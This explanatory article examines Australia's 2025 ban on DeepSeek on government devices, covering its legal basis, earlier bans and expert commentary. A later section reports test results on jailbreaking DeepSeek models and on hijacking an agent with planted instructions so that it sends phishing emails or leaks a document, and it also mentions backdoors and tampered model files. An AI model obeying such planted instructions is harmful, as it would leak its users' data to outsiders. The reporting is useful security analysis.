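# Paul Haskell-Dowland on Australia's DeepSeek Ban and Foreign AI Apps

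## What did Australia ban in February 2025, and how did it differ from earlier bans?

Paul Haskell-Dowland is Professor of Cyber Security Practice at Edith Cowan University in Perth, Western Australia, and comments publicly on foreign-owned apps. He wrote about the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020, almost three years before the Australian government restricted it on official devices. His view of the February 2025 ban on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is of interest because he was considering this kind of risk before the government made policy on it.

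The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023, according to Startup Daily. The company claimed to have trained its AI system for US$5.6 million, a fraction of what OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had invested. In late January 2025, its free chatbot rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Investors began to ask whether American firms needed to spend so much on computing, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value in one trading session, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

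People use the name DeepSeek for both an app and a model, and much of the argument about the ban depends on the difference. The DeepSeek app is a chatbot that the company runs on its own servers, so whatever users type on the phone app or website goes to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model is the trained AI system behind the app. It is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek publishes its parameters, the numbers fixed during training, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. A department that ran the model on its own servers, known as self-hosting, would not have to send its staff's questions to China.

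The day after the ban, Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning at the University of Adelaide, said, "The app has been banned by some, but the model hasn't." His remarks appeared in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), a collection of comments from Australian academics. He added that anyone can inspect the model's code, so people would already have found anything unethical in it. This second claim is weaker, because a model consists mostly of numbers, and reading the code that runs them reveals little about how it will behave. Suranga Seneviratne, a security lecturer at the University of Sydney, listed possible backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) among the known concerns with systems of this type.

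### The direction of 4 February 2025

The government acted through the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), its minimum security rules for federal bodies. The Secretary of Home Affairs, who heads the department, can issue mandatory instructions under the framework, called PSPF directions, after considering advice from the government's technical authorities. Stephanie Foster, the Secretary, issued Direction 001-2025 on the night of Tuesday 4 February. Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices* quotes her finding that DeepSeek's products posed "an unacceptable level of security risk to the Australian Government". She cited the company's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could issue "extrajudicial directions" (orders given without going through a court) about that data that conflict with Australian law. In the quoted passages,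 Foster does not allege that DeepSeek had already given anyone's data to Beijing.

According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, federal bodies had to remove all existing instances of DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices, and prevent anyone from accessing, using or installing them. RNZ (2025) noted that they also had to report back once they had finished. The South Australian Government (2025) adopted much of the federal wording in a ruling for its own agencies, which had to find and delete DeepSeek, install technical controls to keep it out, and tell staff not to use it for government work or paste government information into it.

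The direction binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are federal bodies that are legally part of the government, such as departments. They must obey it because of an instruction that Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, gave in November 2024, which is reproduced in the Department of Home Affairs' *Security of government business*. Foster's direction also went to politicians and their staff, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. It does not bind federal bodies that are legally separate from the government, such as Australia Post, the broadcaster ABC and NBN Co, which runs the national broadband network. All three still blocked DeepSeek within about a week, according to Information Age's *DeepSeek banned at NBN, ABC, AusPost*. The ABC told staff that it had assessed the risks itself and agreed with the directive.

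An agency can seek an exemption only if it needs DeepSeek for national security or regulatory work, which includes compliance and law enforcement. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* gives an idea of what exempt use looks like in that state: a standalone device with no access to official information, a generic email address for the account, and only publicly available information typed in.

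Public servants may still use DeepSeek on their own phones. The framework governs what federal bodies do with their systems and information, and gives the Secretary no general authority over private property. Andrew Charlton, the government's special envoy for cybersecurity, defended the limit as a matter of priorities, calling the exposure of government systems "the main source of the risk". The distinction is less clear when staff read work email on a personal phone. South Australia's ruling requires agencies that allow such access to formally assess the risk of DeepSeek.

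The federal summary mentions only products, applications and web services, so it is less clear whether the ban covers self-hosted models. Victoria and South Australia address this with identical definitions, which cover everything that DeepSeek or its affiliates supply "directly or indirectly" but exclude open-source language models if the entire codebase is open to inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and suitable safeguards are in place. Macquarie University made a similar distinction when it explained the federal direction to its staff. It told those on government-funded projects to remove DeepSeek's services, while its AI team looked into offering a secure version of the models through Microsoft's cloud.

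The states and territories acted at almost the same time. A New South Wales department blocked DeepSeek in late January, before the federal government acted. iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek* reported bans in every other jurisdiction except Tasmania, which followed on 11 February.

### Huawei, TikTok and Kaspersky

Two ministers, Morrison and Fifield (2018), had used Foster's phrase about extrajudicial directions on 23 August 2018 in *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, a statement on fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. They told telecommunications companies that using vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" might breach their duty to protect their networks. The ministers named no company, but in practice their guidance shut out the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, as the Council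 on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) observed at the time. Huawei's Australian arm denied that Beijing controlled it and called the decision unfair, DW reported.

The 5G case rested on an engineering argument that has no counterpart in the DeepSeek direction. Older mobile networks kept sensitive functions, such as authentication and call routing, in a protected core, so an operator could confine a distrusted supplier to the radios at the edge. In 5G those functions move towards the edge, and the separation gradually disappears. Morrison and Fifield said the government had found no combination of technical controls that would sufficiently reduce the risk. The legal basis also differed. The ministers were explaining a statutory duty on private carriers, due to take effect that September, whereas a PSPF direction is an internal government rule and cannot apply to a private company's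 network. The 5G measure, though the oldest of these, therefore went furthest into the private economy.

TikTok came next. On 4 April 2023, the government changed the framework to allow mandatory directions, and the first one restricted TikTok, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Policy update* (2023). The department, which then held the power to issue these directions, gave almost the same reason that Foster would give for DeepSeek: extensive collection of user data and exposure to extrajudicial directions.

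But the TikTok rule was much looser. It covered the phone app but not the website. Cyber Daily's *Australian government TikTok ban is official* (2023) noted this and doubted that it made sense, since websites can also gather large amounts of personal data. The department replied that the mobile app carried the greater risk. An agency's chief security officer could also approve the app for any "legitimate business reason". The DeepSeek direction covered the website as well and did not allow such approvals. Covering the website makes sense for DeepSeek because the sensitive material is whatever the user types, which reaches the company through a browser just as it does through the app.

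On 21 February 2025, seventeen days after the DeepSeek direction, Foster issued another against Kaspersky Lab, the Russian maker of antivirus software. Startup Daily's *Australia bans Russian cybersecurity software firm Kaspersky on government devices* (2025) reported that she cited "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage" and repeated the wording on extrajudicial directions. Agencies had until 1 April to report that they had removed the software. She also wrote that she wanted to send "a strong policy signal" to state governments and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, telecommunications and hospitals, though the framework gave her no power to command either group. The timing is odd if the threat was pressing, since the United States had banned Kaspersky from its departments in 2017.

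| Measure | What it covers | Legal instrument | Who must comply | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G guidance, August 2018 | Network equipment from vendors exposed to foreign direction | Security duty in telecommunications law | All carriers | No vendor named; carriers assess each supplier |
| TikTok, April 2023 | Phone app only | PSPF Direction 001-2023 | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | Any legitimate business reason, with safeguards |
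| DeepSeek, February 2025 | All products, including the website | PSPF Direction 001-2025 | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | National security and regulatory work |
| Kaspersky, February 2025 | All products and web services | PSPF Direction 002-2025 | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | National security and regulatory work |

In October 2025 Foster replaced this case-by-case approach with a standing deny list, which federal bodies had to apply by the end of the month. TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky were the only entries the department had made public, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*.

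### Did DeepSeek's country of origin matter?

Burke described the government's approach as "country-agnostic and focused on the risk to the Australian government and our assets". Van den Hengel disagreed, saying the government had banned the app "because it comes from China, not because of anything particular that it does", and had banned TikTok for the same reason. Daswin de Silva, deputy director of a data analytics centre at La Trobe University, thought that origin was "implied in both bans" and that the decision also nudged the public back towards American services such as ChatGPT.

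Burke's version has some merit. The Kaspersky direction applied the same test to a Russian company within three weeks. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *5G Security Guidance* (2025), which restates the 2018 position, says there is no list of vendors or countries and tells carriers not to limit their checks to particular vendors or countries. As written, the test would cover a company from any country whose government could give it such orders.

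But exposure to a foreign government's orders is a stronger ground for the DeepSeek ban than extensive data collection, the other ground Foster gave. Data collection does not set DeepSeek apart from its rivals; Dana McKay of RMIT University, commenting in the Scimex collection, thought it likely that OpenAI gathers similar information. Exposure to a foreign government's orders, however, depends largely on where a company is based and where it keeps its data. Van den Hengel was therefore right that origin counted, but he went too far in treating it as mere prejudice about nationality, because the direction gives a legal reason why being based in China matters.

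Home Affairs had also restricted American products. In May 2023 it suspended access to ChatGPT and Google's chatbot on its own systems, and the suspension was still in place when the DeepSeek ban arrived, according to Wong's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI from government use*. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs blocks ChatGPT use within government* quotes Mike Pezzullo, then Secretary, telling a Senate committee why. He distinguished use under a contract, where "you know where the data's stored", from anything further, which he was not willing to allow for the time being. He objected to unsupervised use, and vetting or a contract could resolve that objection. The suspension also applied only to his own department. When a parliamentary committee later asked 40 federal bodies about their use of AI, seven had specifically blocked or restricted public generative AI tools, according to the Parliament of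 Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*.

By contrast, the government has since approved some American suppliers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* on generative AI allows federal bodies to use such tools with routine, unclassified government information. It clears OpenAI and Anthropic by name, along with a list of certified hosting companies that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Every other provider must first pass an assessment for foreign ownership, control or influence. OpenAI and Anthropic are also foreign-owned, but the department has given its own assurance for them, so agencies don't need to repeat the assessment.

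In the same set of comments, Kai Riemer of the University of Sydney proposed a rule that really would ignore nationality, under which government data should not be held offshore or outside secure Australian systems, whether in China "or any other country". That rule would cover the public version of ChatGPT whenever it processed data abroad. The government instead chose a test based on whose orders a supplier might have to follow. The test's wording is "country-agnostic", but so far every company that the government has publicly said fails it comes from China or Russia.

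The Chinese foreign ministry accused Australia of politicising "economic, trade and technological issues" and said that China had never required companies or individuals to "illegally collect or store data", according to Government News' *Fed and states block DeepSeek*. In March, Xiao Qian, China's ambassador in Canberra, told *The Australian* that the Australian government was "overstretching" the idea of national security, as Chambers (2025) reported in *Beijing envoy's AI 'overstretch'*. The ministry's denial covers only illegal demands, whereas Foster was worried about orders that conflict with Australian law, and such orders can be lawful in China.

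## What has Paul Haskell-Dowland said about DeepSeek and other foreign apps?

Haskell-Dowland's background is in technical security. His research interests include network monitoring, misuse detection and authentication, and he has more than 25 years of experience in research and education in Britain and Australia, according to Edith Cowan University's profile, *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland*. He also chairs the security and privacy committee of the International Federation for Information Processing, an umbrella body for national computing societies. He worked at the University of Plymouth from 2000 until he moved to Perth in 2016, according to *Paul Haskell-Dowland*, his author page on The Conversation, where academics write for the public. Neither profile lists Chinese law or intelligence among his fields, but some of his comments depend on what the Chinese government can demand of a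 company.

Haskell-Dowland has made no known public statement about DeepSeek or the February 2025 ban. His colleague Mohiuddin Ahmed has commented on both, and the two are easy to confuse because they have written together. In *DeepSeek*, Ahmed (2025) advised casual users to stay "well away" from the chatbot. In a comment that Scimex published the day after the ban, he called it "necessary for national security and sovereignty". Haskell-Dowland himself has commented on TikTok, the AI tools of Google and Microsoft, and the Chinese shopping app Temu.

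### The 2020 article on TikTok

In July 2020 an unnamed federal MP wanted Australia to ban TikTok, and Senator Jim Molan said the Chinese government was misusing it. Haskell-Dowland and Kang (2020), in *China could be using TikTok to spy on Australians*, asked whether the app could really be a spying tool and whether a ban would work. James Jin Kang was a lecturer in computing and security at Haskell-Dowland's university. SBS published the same article under Haskell-Dowland's name alone, but the argument belongs to both of them.

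Haskell-Dowland and Kang wrote that TikTok asks for access to the camera, microphone and contact list, and may also collect the phone's location and information from other apps. The more alarming details came from a proposed class action filed in California in 2019, which alleged that TikTok gathered biometric data, concealed the transfer of data and kept collecting after the user had closed the app. If so, a video might go to the company's servers as soon as the user pressed "next", without the user knowing. They presented these claims as allegations and reported no tests of their own.

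TikTok's Australian manager had said that Australian users' data was stored in Singapore. ByteDance, the parent company, said its data centres were all outside China and that none of its data was subject to Chinese law. The two authors thought that such assurances depended on what counted as "data". A company could keep a video in Singapore but send information extracted from it to China. Chinese authorities could then, hypothetically, identify people by their faces, map the rooms they had filmed in, or make deepfakes (fabricated videos) of particular people.

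Haskell-Dowland and Kang said nobody had proven that any such transfer had happened. To show that the worry was plausible, they noted that the Australian and American defence departments had banned TikTok from their devices and that India had banned it nationwide. The article makes a reasonable case that spying was technically possible, but it gives no evidence that data had reached Beijing, since the bans show only that governments were worried.

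The article's legal argument is less developed. Haskell-Dowland and Kang wrote that "possession of data is more relevant" than where the servers are, because whoever obtains data can use it. They then said that Australian law applies to data on an Australian server, but that once the data goes to another country, that country's laws take precedence. These statements imply different answers to the question of data sovereignty, or which country's laws govern a set of data. If possession matters most, Beijing might be able to put pressure on ByteDance over data held in Singapore, but if location matters most, the data would have to reach China before Chinese law took precedence. The article leaves this open, since they named no Chinese law and did not explain what one could require of ByteDance.

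On the ban itself, they were considering one that covered the whole country, and they expected people to get around it:

- The government could ask Apple and Google to remove TikTok from their Australian stores, but users could download it from another region's store or from a third party.
- Removal from the stores would not delete the app from phones that already had it.
- Internet providers such as Telstra and Optus could block TikTok's servers, but users could get past the block with a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which route traffic through another computer.

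Most of these difficulties arise because a government does not control its citizens' phones, so they matter much less on devices that a department manages itself. Their last objection was that TikTok would keep the data it already had, and nobody could retrieve or erase it without the company's cooperation. That objection applies to any kind of ban. They did not say whether Australia should ban the app.

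### His comments in 2023

Haskell-Dowland's known comments on foreign AI products concern American ones, though the problems he raised don't depend on which country a company comes from. In March 2023, Google and Microsoft announced plans to build generative AI, which produces new text and images, into their office software. The Conversation's *Google and Microsoft are bringing AI to Word, Excel, Gmail and more* explained that Microsoft's version, Copilot, would work inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland (2023) pointed out that neither company had given any sign of an offline version, so people would have to upload whatever they wanted the AI to work on. They wrote that uploaded data is at greater risk of a breach than data that stays on the user's own device. They were also unenthusiastic about giving "the biggest corporations in the world" more ways to collect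 people's data.

The government restricted TikTok on official devices a few weeks later, and Haskell-Dowland is not known to have commented on that decision either. In June he spoke about Temu in The New Daily's *What to consider when using Chinese shopping app Temu* (2023). Researchers had found malware in the app of Pinduoduo, a shopping platform with the same parent company, and most of the team that developed it had reportedly moved to Temu. Haskell-Dowland was not especially worried about malware. He said the infected copies seemed to have come mostly from unofficial app stores, and that downloading Temu from Apple or Google was no riskier in this respect than downloading any other app from them. He thought the bigger risk was letting the app have personal or sensitive information.

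That was also his main concern in the two earlier articles, but he was now more direct about China. In 2020 he and Kang treated access by the Chinese authorities as hypothetical. In the interview, he said that Temu's data was accessible to the Chinese company and, where appropriate, its parent companies, and that under Chinese legislation there was "the probability" that it could reach the Communist Party through government bodies. He again named no law, and since he was speaking in an interview, he may have meant only "possibility".

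Ausma Bernot, a criminology researcher at Charles Sturt University, was more sceptical in the same article. She called the risk of a China-related app handing a user's information to the authorities "very remote" and said that intelligence agencies had better ways of getting it. Their views are easier to reconcile if Haskell-Dowland meant only that Chinese law allows access, since a government could have that power but rarely use it on ordinary shoppers. He did say, though, that the United States was probably worried that enough data about a person's shopping could reveal that they worked for the military or an intelligence agency.

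## What happens to data typed into DeepSeek, and whose law governs it?

In their 2020 article on TikTok, Haskell-Dowland and Kang left open whether the location of data or the company holding it decides which country's law applies. For the DeepSeek app, Chinese law applies either way, because a company in Hangzhou runs the service and stores the data in China. In its current privacy policy, last updated on 10 February, DeepSeek (2026) says that "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data" there. It is harder to find out who else has received that data, and whether the Chinese government has ever asked for it.

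### What does DeepSeek collect?

According to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025), DeepSeek's privacy policy at the time of the ban covered chat and search history, the user's device, their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), activity from other apps, and keystroke patterns. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Scimex that keystroke patterns, the rhythm of a person's typing, are "as individual as fingerprints". She worried that someone could use them to link an official's work and private accounts, and so gain leverage over the official.

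DeepSeek has since told South Korea's privacy regulator that it never collected keystroke patterns. It said it included the clause while still designing the service and has now removed it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The newspaper mentions no independent check of the company's account. But McKay was also relying on the policy and not on a test of the app, so keystroke collection is now one of the weaker arguments for the ban.

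A later version of the list, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, leaves out keystrokes. It still covers whatever users type or upload, their chat history, device model, operating system, IP address, approximate location and the features they use. DeepSeek also assigns ID numbers to recognise someone who logs in from several devices. DeepSeek keeps what people type for as long as they have an account, under its 2026 policy.

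DeepSeek's policy still places the data on servers in China, as did the version dated ten days after the ban (DeepSeek, 2025). But the company may now use more kinds of data to improve and train its technology, at least as it describes this to European users. In February 2025 the list included typed text, device details and usage logs, and by 2026 DeepSeek had added account details, location and cookies. Users can now opt out of training by changing a setting, whereas under the earlier policy they had to send an email.

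The Korean regulator also found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, without telling users or getting their permission. DeepSeek said it needed the service to improve security and the app's interface. The regulator replied that this did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek had stopped sending them by 10 April 2025. When Korean downloads resumed later that month, the regulator had not yet confirmed that the prompts already sent had been deleted, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The investigation concerned Korean users, but it is the clearest evidence that text typed into DeepSeek has gone to another Chinese company.

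### What can the Chinese government demand?

Haskell-Dowland warned in 2023 that Chinese legislation could let the Communist Party obtain an app's data, but he didn't name a law. Three are especially relevant. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. It requires the agencies to go through a strict approval process, but not to get a court's approval. Such demands are close to what Stephanie Foster called "extrajudicial directions" when she issued the ban.

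The Chinese government could use these laws to demand a user's prompts from DeepSeek, but neither the Korean regulator nor the security researchers who examined the service in early 2025 reported that the government had obtained any. Researchers did find a disguised script on the website's login page that connected to computers owned by China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. Fortune (2025) reported that the code "could send" some login information there.

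The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because the intelligence law requires secrecy and outsiders would probably not hear of a request. Still, George Buchanan of RMIT University went beyond the evidence when he told Scimex there was "a certainty" that government data would leak to the Chinese government without a ban.

European regulators have tried to apply their own law to the data, with little success. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) called the transfer of users' data to China unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies declined to remove it, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question* by Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble. He also doubts that "transfer" is the right legal term, because DeepSeek collects the data directly from users and no European company exports it. Australран users also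 send their text directly to DeepSeek, so a regulator has no company in Australia that it could order to withhold the data.

### How secure was the service in early 2025?

NowSecure (2025), an American company that sells app-security testing, published the most detailed test of the app two days after the ban. Its staff ran the app on real iPhones, inspected what it sent, and found that DeepSeek had switched off an Apple safeguard that stops apps from sending sensitive data without encryption. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device details unencrypted, including the language setting and operating system. Anyone with access to a network along the way could read those details, and an attacker could change them.

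The app also used an outdated encryption method, Triple DES, with the key written into the app's code, so anyone who extracted the key could decrypt whatever it protected. In the case NowSecure traced, that was a user ID the app had generated. The testers also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a database on the phone, though an attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone.

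These were basic mistakes, but they didn't show that outsiders could read conversations on their way to DeepSeek. NowSecure warned that prompts were at risk, but the chat traffic uses encrypted connections in its own list of network addresses. NowSecure tested only the iPhone app. Its founder, Andrew Hoog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the company had not finished an in-depth analysis of the Android version but had little reason to expect a very different design.

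An exposed database threatened users more directly, because it contained conversations. In late January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and noticed unusual open ports, or network entry points, on two of them. These led to a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries, including chat history and secret keys in plain text, and anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. Wiz also warned that an attacker might have been able to take passwords and files from the server, but it did not test this because it avoided intrusive queries. It did not report whether anyone else had already accessed the database.

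DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported the problem. By April it had also addressed several flaws that foreign media had criticised, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, which does not list them. No public retest of the iPhone app is known, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed everything NowSecure found.

These flaws had nothing to do with Chinese law, and a careless company in any country could have made the same mistakes. They are a reason to avoid the app until DeepSeek fixes them, but the legal concern would remain even if the software were perfect.

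### One draft paper in three systems

Suppose a public servant pastes a draft policy paper into a chatbot and asks for a summary. They might use the DeepSeek app, the public version of an American chatbot, or a DeepSeek model that their department hosts itself.

| | DeepSeek app | American company's chatbot | Self-hosted DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text goes | DeepSeek's servers in China | The company's servers, often outside Australia | The department's own servers |
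| Who can read it | DeepSeek, its suppliers and, on demand, Chinese authorities | The company, its suppliers and, on demand, American authorities | Staff who run the system |
| Whose law applies | Chinese law, with Australian law hard to enforce | American law, and Australian law where it covers the company | Australian law |
| What risks remain | Foreign government access, a breach, use in training | Foreign government access, a breach, use in training | Biased output, manipulation of the model, a breach of the department's systems |

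If the draft leaked from the DeepSeek app, the department would have little recourse. DeepSeek's terms of use (2026) place disputes under mainland Chinese law, allow lawsuits in the courts where the company has its registered office, and cap its liability to a non-paying user at one hundred dollars where the law permits. Privacy law might not help either, because it protects personal information and a draft on trade policy might not contain any.

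Device details can also make the text more revealing. NowSecure imagined two people asking the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student working on a research paper. The other is using a connection registered to an American emergency-services network, which would give a foreign intelligence agency more reason to take an interest. Similarly, a draft is more useful to a foreign government that knows who was working on it.

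### Is an American chatbot any safer?

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Scimex that people should keep sensitive material out of every chatbot, American or Chinese. Kai Riemer similarly proposed keeping government data out of all offshore systems.

They are right that the companies collect much the same data. In his article that Inforrm republished, Mohiuddin Ahmed called DeepSeek's collection "broadly similar" to that of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek's website has even shared less with outside companies than some American rivals. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbot websites and recorded what each one sent to outside companies. Seventeen sent something. DeepSeek sent only an identifier for the chat, while Claude sent the user's name and email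 address to the supplier of its customer-support tool. But the test could not show what DeepSeek itself did with the text once it arrived in China, which is the main worry with the draft paper.

In reply to the comparison with OpenAI, McKay argued that Australia can legislate for how American companies handle data, whereas Chinese companies "will require diplomatic solutions". South Korea's experience suggests that this is too simple, because its regulator got DeepSeek to stop sending prompts to Volcano Engine, let users opt out of training, and rewrite its privacy policy. DeepSeek was less cooperative in Europe, where it at first claimed that EU law did not apply to it, according to Christakis. Australia could therefore make rules for DeepSeek with some chance that it would follow them, but could not release the company from its duties to the Chinese government, and South Korea did not do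 so either.

In RMIT University's *DeepSeek blocked on government devices* (2025), McKay also argued that OpenAI gives data to a government only to comply with relevant laws, typically where someone may have committed a crime, whereas China can also use data for economic or social reasons. This understates American powers, which Australia can't change any more than it can change China's. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls even when the company stores it abroad, so keeping the draft on a server in Sydney would not put it beyond their reach. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without suspecting those foreigners of a crime.

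The stronger argument for the American chatbot is that the United States is an ally and its companies can challenge government demands in independent courts. That may be enough for routine material, especially if a contract specifies where the company stores the text and bars training on it. But Walsh's advice is still sound for a confidential draft on a public account.

### What does self-hosting leave unsolved?

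Self-hosting a DeepSeek model removes the data-sovereignty problem almost entirely. As Christakis notes, the text stays on the organisation's own servers, where neither Chinese disclosure laws nor DeepSeek's security lapses can affect it. Renting the model from a cloud company such as Microsoft offers less protection, because the text is kept from DeepSeek but goes to the cloud company. Its legal position is then much the same as if it had been typed into an American chatbot.

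The model itself can still cause problems. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek models on its own computers in 2025. According to Christakis, it found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The censorship seemed to be part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website, so running the model in Canberra would not remove it. If the draft were about Taiwan, the summary might be slanted in ways the public servant didn't notice.

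CAISI also found DeepSeek's models easier to manipulate, though this matters little to someone who only wants a summary. When CAISI used jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's models complied with 94 to 100 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

Hijacking is a bigger concern for a department. It can happen when a model works as an agent, able to take actions such as sending email, and someone plants instructions in the material it reads. In simulated tests, attackers got DeepSeek's V3.1 model to send phishing emails 48 per cent of the time but never got OpenAI's GPT-5 to do so. If the department connected its model to email, hidden instructions in a document could cause it to send the draft to an outsider, and the department would lose the main benefit of self-hosting.

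The comparison probably favors the American models somewhat. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5, so CAISI would have had to test it through a service where OpenAI can add safeguards, whereas it tested DeepSeek's models without such a service. A department could add safeguards to DeepSeek's models too. The tests also date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

The source of the downloaded files also matters. Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official files for DeepSeek's R1 model, but did find versions altered by other people that could run harmful code as soon as someone loaded them. Even the official version requires a setting that allows code supplied with the model to run, so a department would need to check that code first. Such checks might not find the kind of backdoor Suranga Seneviratne mentioned, though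 he did not claim that DeepSeek's models contain one.

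## Does a ban on government devices reduce the risk?

The ban works best against the simplest kind of leak, in which a public servant pastes a draft policy paper into DeepSeek at work. A department controls its own laptops and phones, so it can enforce the ban on them. Deleting the app also protects other data on the device. Suranga Seneviratne told Scimex that the app's access to the clipboard was a risk, and a clipboard may hold text the user copied for another purpose.

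Blocking the website on a department's network can also stop DeepSeek from learning which policies the government is considering. Dana McKay told the ABC that DeepSeek collects IP addresses, so it could probably tell when someone was connecting from a government device, and their questions might then reveal those policies (Murphy, 2025, *Should we ban DeepSeek AI from all Australian devices?*).

The ban cannot retrieve text that staff have already sent, a limit that Haskell-Dowland and Kang noted for TikTok in 2020. It also doesn't cover personal phones. Vitomir Kovanović of the University of South Australia imagined a minister using DeepSeek to draft a sensitive document, and he wanted a ban on using such apps "from any device and for any purpose". A minister could do this at home, but a rule about government information, like the one South Australia gave its staff, would deal with that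 without restricting everyone else.

Andrew Charlton, then the government's cybersecurity envoy, defended a narrower aim of keeping apps like DeepSeek away from systems that hold sensitive information. That is a sensible start, because those systems contain more that a foreign government would want, and staff lose only one chatbot. How much the ban helps depends on whether staff switch to an approved service, which is safer, or use their own phones, which takes their work out of the department's control.

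### Banning one product at a time

George Buchanan of RMIT University thought the ban necessary but "weak", because it dealt with a single tool. He told Scimex that DeepSeek's rapid rise showed how easily new rivals could appear, and that each would need its own ban. He wanted a general policy on the security and control of all government data.

Alastair MacGibbon of the security company CyberCX also objected to playing "whack-a-mole" with each new Chinese technology, according to Packham (2025) in *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*. Buchanan would protect the data from every supplier, whereas MacGibbon would crack down on software and devices "connected or controlled" by China. He included internet-connected Chinese cars, and suggested that someone could turn off their overload protections "so the cars explode". His rule would cover new Chinese products sooner,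 but it would not address careless companies in other countries.

McKay saw the same problem and suggested either a broader policy on Chinese-owned companies or "data diplomacy" with China. "Maybe we should be having a conversation, rather than clamping down," she said in Shepparton News' *Call for data diplomacy with China after DeepSeek ban*. Home Affairs had also hoped to speak to DeepSeek, but told the ABC in March 2025 that it had received no formal communication from the company.

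In the government's defence, a general policy takes time to write, and Stephanie Foster could issue a direction overnight while DeepSeek was at the top of the download charts. The government has since moved some way towards what Buchanan wanted. Under its guidance on generative AI, agencies now have to consider the risk of a new chatbot even if it hasn't been banned. His criticism was stronger in February 2025 than it is now, although the guidance covers only generative AI and many other apps collect data.

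### Should the ban cover critical infrastructure?

The day after the ban, Home Affairs briefed companies that run critical infrastructure. A senior government source told *The Australian* that the companies received "strong encouragement for similar action". Packham reported that the government could have used the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to require regulated companies in power, communications, finance and transport to ban DeepSeek, but chose not to.

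James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, said that if DeepSeek was too risky for public servants, "then it's hardly safe for critical infrastructure either". He noted that Australian intelligence agencies had accused the Chinese government and its proxies of scanning critical infrastructure networks for weaknesses they could later use for sabotage. Justin Bassi, head of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, could see why government communications might need special protection, but not why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to critical infrastructure.

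MacGibbon, a former national cybersecurity adviser, wanted regulators to order banks and telecommunications companies to ban DeepSeek, or to strongly advise a ban where regulators lacked the power to order one. He said businesses wanted direction because they didn't want to invest in a technology and later learn they couldn't use it. His colleague Luke Roache, CyberCX's chief commercial officer, added hospitals and airports to the list. CyberCX sells security services and advised the government on the original ban, so it knew the issue well but could also gain business from a wider ban.

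Roache warned that the Chinese state could disrupt such technologies, turn them off or use them for surveillance. For a chatbot, surveillance is the most convincing of these risks. An engineer who pasted a network diagram into DeepSeek could help someone planning an attack, but a power company would still be able to supply electricity if its office lost access to a chatbot. Connecting the service to the company's operational systems would be more dangerous, but the company could forbid such connections without banning the app.

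The critics still have the better argument. Foster's concern about foreign orders applies equally to an electricity company's confidential data, and the government had already accepted in the 5G case that security could justify limits on private companies. Encouragement may have achieved part of what a wider ban would, since many Australian businesses have blocked DeepSeek, according to Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026). But a company that ignored the advice would face no penalty.

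### Would a public ban work?

Some experts told the ABC that Australia should consider following Italy and South Korea, which had removed DeepSeek from their app stores. Jonathan Kummerfeld, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, thought this would have little effect because people could still use the website. He said the government can block a website on its own networks, but Australia has no national firewall, and building one would raise concerns about free speech. Haskell-Dowland and Kang had made a similar point about a national TikTok ban.

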